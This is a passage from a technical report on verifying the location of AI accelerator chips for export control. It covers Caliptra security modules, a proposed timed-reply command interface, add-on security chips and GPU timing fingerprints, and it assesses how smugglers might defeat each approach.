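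Caliptra also doesn't store the keys it creates through these commands. It encrypts each key and returns it to the processor that requested it, which has to send the encrypted key back with every request. The encrypted key should be useless to a decoy in Tokyo. But Caliptra can't reliably erase a session key after 100 rounds, because that processor can save the encrypted copy and send it again. The owner could then keep measuring the chip's power use while it uses the same key.

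The speed of the commands is also uncertain. CHIPS Alliance says they are "not meant to be high-performance". The HMAC circuit needs only 0.0008 ms, but there seems to be no published time for a complete mailbox request. Even 0.1 ms would be acceptable, since it would add only 10 km to the radius.

Finally, a landmark's message has to reach Caliptra. CHIPS Alliance's *External Mailbox (MCI Mailbox) Commands Spec* covers requests from outside the security block. Its summary lists AES, hashing, random numbers, signing, signature checking and key exchange, but not HMAC. Caliptra can't initiate contact with the landmark because, according to the Hot Chips slides, it "can only speak when spoken to". This should reassure anyone worried that it might secretly report to the US government, but it also means that the accelerator's own firmware has to carry every message.

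These gaps seem to be in the firmware rather than the circuits, so an update could probably add a location command to an accelerator with Caliptra 2. CHIPS Alliance has already updated the firmware from version 2.0.1 to 2.1. Because the code is open, outsiders could write the command and test it in simulation, which they can't do with Nvidia's firmware. The chip maker would still have to sign the new firmware.

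OpenTitan is an open alternative to Caliptra. The project describes a version of its module for use inside larger chips, with a mailbox that offers key derivation, random seeds, signing and attestation.

### A separate chip as a stopgap

A separate security chip could be ready sooner than a new accelerator, and its functions are simple. Microchip's *5.2 Asymmetric Cryptography Commands* lists only five commands for one such chip, which generate a key, sign, verify a signature, agree on a shared secret, and check the host's software at start-up. The first four cover most of the untimed set-up.

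The cost is small. Suppose the part costs $10 and a technician who earns $60 an hour needs half an hour to fit it. That comes to $40 per accelerator, or $400,000 for 10,000 of them, plus the cost of half an hour of downtime for each.

Locating a separate chip does not locate the accelerator unless the accelerator can quickly prove that it is near the chip. Attestation reports are too slow for that, so the accelerator would need to give a quick keyed reply, which is the missing function. With that function, the accelerator could reply to the landmark directly, and the separate chip would be mostly redundant.

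CHIPS Alliance gives another reason to prefer a module on the die. It warns that a reasonably skilled attacker can bypass the checks of a separate root of trust by inserting a device between it and the board's flash memory.

A separate chip is therefore worth fitting only if inspectors also visit. They could seal the chip to the accelerator's board and check the seal for damage. Between visits, the timed replies would show that the chip hadn't moved.

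The table compares the three routes. The time for a separate chip is Petrie and Aarne's estimate for a much more elaborate system.

| | New firmware | Caliptra in the next chip | Separate security chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soonest deployment | About 6 months | 2–3 years | 2–4 years or less |
| Extra area on the accelerator die | None | About 0.25 mm² | None |
| Cost | Under $1 million in total | Design work, plus less than $9 of silicon per chip | About $40 per accelerator in the example |
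| Works for accelerators already sold | Yes, if they have the right circuits | No | Yes, if someone fits it |
| What the reply locates | The accelerator | The accelerator | The separate chip |
| Main uncertainty | Whether an existing processor can hide a key from the driver and answer quickly | How well the chip maker protects the fuses, and who adds the location command | Whether the accelerator is still attached |

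The first two routes work best together. Nvidia could offer a keyed reply in firmware now, if its processors allow it, and build a better-documented module into later generations. If the firmware and the module accepted the same commands from landmarks, the landmarks could time either kind of chip in the same way.

### A minimal interface

Five commands are enough for the protocol described earlier. The names are invented. The last column shows how much of each command Caliptra 2 could already supply.

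| Command | What the host sends | What the module returns | What the module must enforce | Already in Caliptra 2? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDENTIFY | Nothing | Its certificates and firmware hashes | It reveals no secret | Yes |
| OPEN | The landmark's name, nonce and public value | A session number, its own nonce and public value, and a signature over both sides' values | It signs only a public value that it has just generated itself | The parts are there, but not this rule |
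| CONFIRM | The session number and the landmark's signature | "Accepted" or "rejected" | It derives the session key only if the signature is valid, and never releases that key | The parts are there, but not this rule |
| ANSWER | The session number, a round number and a 128-bit nonce | A 128-bit tag | It answers each round once and stops after 100 | HMAC, but no limit on rounds |
| CLOSE | The session number | A signed list of the nonces it answered | It erases the session key before it returns the list | Signing, but no reliable way to erase the key |

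Only ANSWER is timed. With a 4-byte session number and a 1-byte round number, the request is 21 bytes and the reply is 16, so each fits in one packet. The module should handle ANSWER ahead of all other work and compute the whole tag in one step. If the module always finished within 0.05 ms, the delay would add at most 5 km to the radius, and the verifier wouldn't have to subtract anything.

The module needs very little memory. A list of 100 nonces takes up 1,600 bytes.

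OPEN and CLOSE each produce a signature, which lets the owner measure the chip's power use while it handles its private key. The module should therefore wait a minute before each new session, including the first after a restart. The owner could then collect at most 2,880 signatures a day and would need almost a year to collect a million. For an honest owner whose chip has five landmarks, the waits would total only five minutes a day.

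The list of commands is also short enough for a suspicious buyer to check. None of the commands reads the accelerator's memory, runs new code, or slows or stops the chip. None signs or authenticates arbitrary messages, because an attacker could use such a command to forge them.

The module still needs trusted public keys to check the landmarks' signatures in CONFIRM. The simplest solution is to list the landmark operators' keys in the signed firmware, but the manufacturer would then decide who could check the chip's location. An American manufacturer might list only the Commerce Department's landmarks. If countries wanted to use the same chips to verify a treaty, they would have to agree on a longer list, and each would want to be sure that a later firmware update couldn't remove its landmarks.

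## Identifying GPUs already sold by measuring them

No GPU in use today is known to give a landmark a quick keyed reply, and a laboratory might be able to extract the keys that some GPUs hold. Tee and Happel therefore propose recognising a GPU by its internal timing, which differs slightly between GPUs of the same model and can be measured with ordinary software. The method needs no stored key, new circuits or new firmware from Nvidia.

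### Why identical GPUs differ

A data-centre GPU contains many small processors, called streaming multiprocessors (SMs), which share a large on-chip memory cache. Some SMs are farther from the cache than others and wait longer for data. *Non-Uniform L2 Cache Latency Across the Streaming Multiprocessors of an NVIDIA L40* (2026) reports that the average wait varied by 57 clock cycles across one GPU's 142 SMs. Repeated measurements typically varied by only 0.006 cycles, so the differences between SMs are easy to detect.

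Part of such a pattern comes from the design and is the same in every GPU of that model. But large dies usually have defects, and the manufacturer permanently turns off the affected SMs. An H200 has 132 working SMs. Which SMs are turned off depends on each die's defects, according to *Dissecting How Die Scaling Breaks GPU Fine-grained Scheduling* (2026). Some GPUs are also slower than others of the same model. *PAL* (2024) describes measurements of five clusters, each with 400 to 27,000 GPUs of the same model, in which the slow GPUs stayed slow.

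Laor, Mehanna and colleagues (2022), in *DRAWNAPART*, used such differences to recognise people's computers through their web browsers. To check that the silicon was responsible, they swapped only the processors, including the built-in GPUs, of two identical PCs. Their program then identified each PC by its new processor.

### A race for a shared counter

Tee and Happel make the SMs race one another, which improves on a method that Hohentanner, Kemmerzell and Florschütz (2025), in *Unveiling Privacy Risks in WebGPU through Hardware-based Device Fingerprinting*, developed for browsers. It works as follows:

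1. The verifier sends a seed, a number from which the GPU generates a longer series of random-looking numbers.
2. In each SM, those numbers select one thread (a single strand of computation) and a short delay.
3. After its delay, the thread reads a counter that all the SMs share and adds one to it. The value it read shows its place in the race.
4. The GPU repeats the race many times with new threads and delays, and joins the results into a fingerprint.

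A new seed gives a different fingerprint, so an owner can't replay an old fingerprint. Even if seeds were only 32 bits long, one GPU would need almost 400 years to record its fingerprints for all of them.

Tee and Happel rented 24 H200s and ran the function ten times per seed on each GPU, using two seeds, for 480 runs in total. Each run took about 2.9 seconds. For each GPU and seed, they registered the fingerprints from eight runs and compared the other two with every GPU's registered fingerprints for that seed. The closest match was the right GPU 98.8% of the time. When they used the better match from two runs, it was right every time. In a separate test of eight GPUs with 16 seeds, different seeds gave clearly different fingerprints.

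### A map of delays

In *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, Alpay and Alpay measure the delays directly. Their program maps the delays by timing how long each SM takes to read from different parts of the GPU's memory. They made about one map a minute for six hours on an RTX 5090 at full load. A typical SM's delay varied by 0.09 cycles, and every map had a correlation of more than 0.9997 with the first.

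They then compared this GPU with an RTX PRO 6000. After they removed differences in average speed, a simple program matched every SM's delays to the right GPU. But the two are different products, with 170 and 188 SMs, so counting the SMs would also tell them apart. The test doesn't show that the method can distinguish two RTX 5090s, and Alpay and Alpay leave that question to earlier research.

They also checked the location of a B200 by timing connections to its server from 169 public measurement points. They discarded one point because it reported an impossibly short time. The rest placed the server within 44 km of its declared data centre and ruled out all 11 decoy sites. In another run, with 30 reference points, the smallest circle in which the server could be had a radius of 3,168 km. That run ruled out only nine of 11 decoys and left Reykjavik as a possible location for a server that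 was supposed to be in Sofia.

The 44 km figure is good evidence about the server's network connection but no evidence about the GPU, which was not part of the timed exchange.

### What 24 GPUs can show about 10,000

Tee and Happel give a 95% confidence interval of 98.5% to 100% for the better of two runs. This interval describes how well the method would do on more runs of the same 24 GPUs, not on other GPUs.

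Twenty-four GPUs make 276 pairs. If 1% of all pairs of H200s were too similar to tell apart, a sample of 276 pairs would still have about a 6% chance of containing no such pair, treating the pairs as independent. At that 1% rate, each GPU in a data centre of 10,000 would have about 100 lookalikes. An owner could keep one GPU in Tokyo to stand in for its lookalikes in Shanghai.

Larger tests have been less successful, although they are not directly comparable. Hohentanner and colleagues recognised the right device 70% of the time in a pool of 500. Laor and colleagues reached 95.8% on ten identical PCs with Nvidia GPUs, but only 63.7% on 23 identical PCs with Intel graphics. Among about 2,000 volunteers' devices, they found the right one 5.4% of the time after one earlier visit and 9.2% after ten, compared with 0.05% for guessing. Browsers restrict access to the GPU and give only coarse timings,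 so a program running directly on an idle H200 should do much better.

The verifier's task is also easier than picking one GPU out of thousands, because the owner has to say which GPU is answering. The verifier only has to check whether the new fingerprint is close enough to the one registered for that GPU. Tee and Happel found that fingerprints from the same GPU occasionally varied a lot, so a strict limit would cause false alarms, and loosening it would let GPUs with similar fingerprints pass. If 1.2% of checks on genuine GPUs failed, checking 10,000 GPUs daily would produce 120 false alarms each day.

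It is also unclear how long a fingerprint lasts. Laor and colleagues tested 21 PCs for 24 days and found that accuracy in one browser fell slightly over time. Hohentanner and colleagues report stable accuracy under various device conditions, based on over 2 million fingerprints. Tee and Happel haven't yet established whether their fingerprints survive restarts, transport, temperature changes or years of use.

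### How much distance 2.9 seconds can hide

The landmark would have to subtract the computing time, because 2.9 seconds would otherwise add 290,000 km to the radius. An owner who has made the function 1% faster would then gain 29 ms, which at fibre speed could put the GPU 2,900 km outside the circle that the verifier calculates. Relaying the challenge from Tokyo to Shanghai adds about 18 ms, so a speed-up of about 0.6% would hide it.

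An owner could look for that 0.6% by raising the GPU's clock speed or rewriting the code. In *SAGE*, Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues (2022) wrote a timed function that checks whether anyone has tampered with an A100's software. Their hand-tuned machine code ran about 230% faster than the version Nvidia's tools produced. Hand-tuning might save less time on Tee and Happel's function because it consists of races and delays, but Tee and Happel developed it by trial and error and don't claim it is as fast as possible.

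Ivanov and colleagues' function used 99% of the GPU's peak performance, so better code could make it only slightly faster. It took 0.494 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 0.9 ms. They accepted any result up to 2.3 ms slower than average, which is enough to hide a 230 km relay. This margin was reasonable for their purpose because they assumed the verifier was in the same server as the GPU. *Remote Attestation* (2021), a review of such methods, warns that the timing is unreliable if the two are not directly connected.

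A shorter function would help. In *LockedApart*, Laor and Oren made GPU threads compete for a lock that only one thread can hold at a time. On Samsung phones, this took about 0.05 seconds, compared with 16 seconds for the earlier browser method. They tested only four phones and six PCs.

The table shows how far outside the calculated circle a chip could be if its owner finished sooner than the verifier expected.

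| Computation | Time | Owner saves 0.1% | Owner saves 1% | Owner saves 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tee and Happel's fingerprint | 2.9 s | 290 km | 2,900 km | 29,000 km |
| Ivanov and colleagues' software check | 0.494 s | 49 km | 494 km | 4,940 km |
| Laor and Oren's fingerprint on a phone | 0.05 s | 5 km | 50 km | 500 km |
| HMAC | 0.005 ms | 0.5 m | 5 m | 50 m |

Splitting the fingerprint into parts could also reduce the error. The landmark could send 100 small seeds, each only after receiving the answer to the previous one. Each answer would take 29 ms to compute, so a 1% speed-up would save 0.29 ms, equivalent to 29 km. A relay to Shanghai would still delay every answer by 18 ms. The 100 answers together could identify the GPU even if one alone is not enough. This is only a suggestion, and the GPU might behave differently if it had to pause between parts.

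Honest GPUs also vary in speed. According to *PAL*, temperature and power limits affect performance, and if a warm room slowed a GPU by 1%, its reply would be 29 ms late.

### Can the verifier check the fingerprint separately?

The landmark could time a short reply and then request the fingerprint without a time limit, but it would be difficult to show that the reply and the fingerprint came from the same place.

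Alpay and Alpay put the delay map and the network measurements in one certificate and protect them with a hash. The hash reveals later changes, but it doesn't show that one machine produced both. They argue that the map prevents relay attacks because a proxy can't reproduce the registered GPU's delays. However, a cheap computer in Tokyo could answer the timed messages itself and take as long as it needs to fetch the map from the GPU in Shanghai. Since the map doesn't depend on a seed, the owner could even submit an old one with a little noise added.

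A temporary key would be a stronger link. In Ivanov and colleagues' scheme, the GPU and the verifier use the result of the timed function to authenticate a key exchange. A GPU could similarly agree on a key while it computed its fingerprint, then use that key for quick HMAC replies, but this works only if the owner can't copy the key. Their scheme assumes that the GPU's driver is trustworthy and that nobody physically attacks the chip, but a smuggler controls the driver. A GPU that could keep a temporary key secret from its owner could probably keep a permanent one secret too.

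A separate fingerprint also wouldn't expose a decoy that has a stolen key, because the decoy could forward the fingerprint request to the real GPU. The fingerprint would still show that the GPU works and that the owner can reach it, which could be useful for older GPUs, such as the A100, that Fleet Intelligence doesn't attest.

### Could a computer imitate the GPU?

A GPU's answers to seeds resemble those of a strong PUF, and machine-learning programs have learned to predict the answers of some strong PUFs. Each answer takes 2.9 seconds, so an owner could collect almost 30,000 a day as training data. An SRAM PUF avoids this problem because its reading never leaves the chip.

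Several measurements suggest that a simulation might be possible. In the L40 study, a formula that added one number for the SM and one for the part of the cache explained 87% of the variation in delays. *Uncovering the Memory Hierarchy of Modern NVIDIA GPUs for Accurate Simulation* (2026) describes how to recover the cache layout of Nvidia's H20 by timing it. Predicting the winners of thousands of close races is much harder than predicting average delays. But a decoy's answers only have to match the real GPU's about as closely as two honest runs on the same GPU match each other, and the decoy has 2.9 seconds to compute them.

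Tee and Happel acknowledge that they haven't ruled this out, and call for repeated attempts to break the method. They also suggest developing many functions and keeping some in reserve, so that an owner wouldn't know what to simulate. This would work best for new GPUs, which the manufacturer could measure with the secret functions before sale.

Registering GPUs already sold is harder. An owner who registered a GPU remotely could substitute a different one. If an inspector registered it on the owner's server, the owner could record every seed and answer and replay them later. The inspector would have to move each GPU to a trusted machine. Daily checks for five years would need 1,825 seeds. At eight runs per seed, as in Tee and Happel's test, registration would take almost 12 hours per GPU. The list of seeds and answers would have to stay secret, as with a strong PUF.

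Software can't easily turn an existing GPU's memory into a PUF either. *Investigating SRAM PUFs in large CPUs and GPUs* (2015) reports that the memory start-up values in an Nvidia GTX 295 worked as a PUF, but newer drivers appeared to clear much of that memory. Anyone with full control of the machine, including the smuggler, could also read the values.

### Where fingerprints could help

Fingerprints look most promising for inspections, where officials don't have to time the GPU's response over the internet. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that the Bureau of Industry and Security pick serial numbers at random and give owners 24 to 48 hours to send those GPUs to a nearby US embassy or similar office. They warn that an owner might put the right serial number on the wrong chip. A signature from the GPU would usually expose this, but a replica with a stolen key could pass. If officials also ran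 the fingerprinting function on their own machine, the replica would have to match the original GPU's timing as well. Tests would first have to show that the fingerprint stays stable after a GPU is removed and shipped.

Cloud customers could use fingerprints too. A customer who measures a rented GPU every week would probably notice if the provider replaced it, and the provider has little reason to build a simulator to hide the swap.

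The table gives a judgement for each use. The two key columns assume that the chip can return a quick keyed reply.

| Use | Adversary | Key stored in fuses | Key from a built-in PUF | Timing fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A customer checks for a swapped GPU | Minimally adversarial | Adequate | Adequate | Probably adequate for weeks, untested for years |
| An inspector identifies a GPU on a trusted machine | Covertly adversarial | Adequate unless someone has copied the key | Adequate unless someone has copied the key | Useful second check if it survives shipping |
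| A landmark checks location remotely | Covertly adversarial | Adequate if the key is hard to extract | Adequate if the key is hard to extract | Inadequate at 2.9 seconds |
| A landmark checks the location of a smuggler's GPUs | Openly adversarial about tampering | Adequate only if each extraction is slow and expensive | The same, with extra protection while the power is off | Inadequate, because he might speed it up or simulate it |
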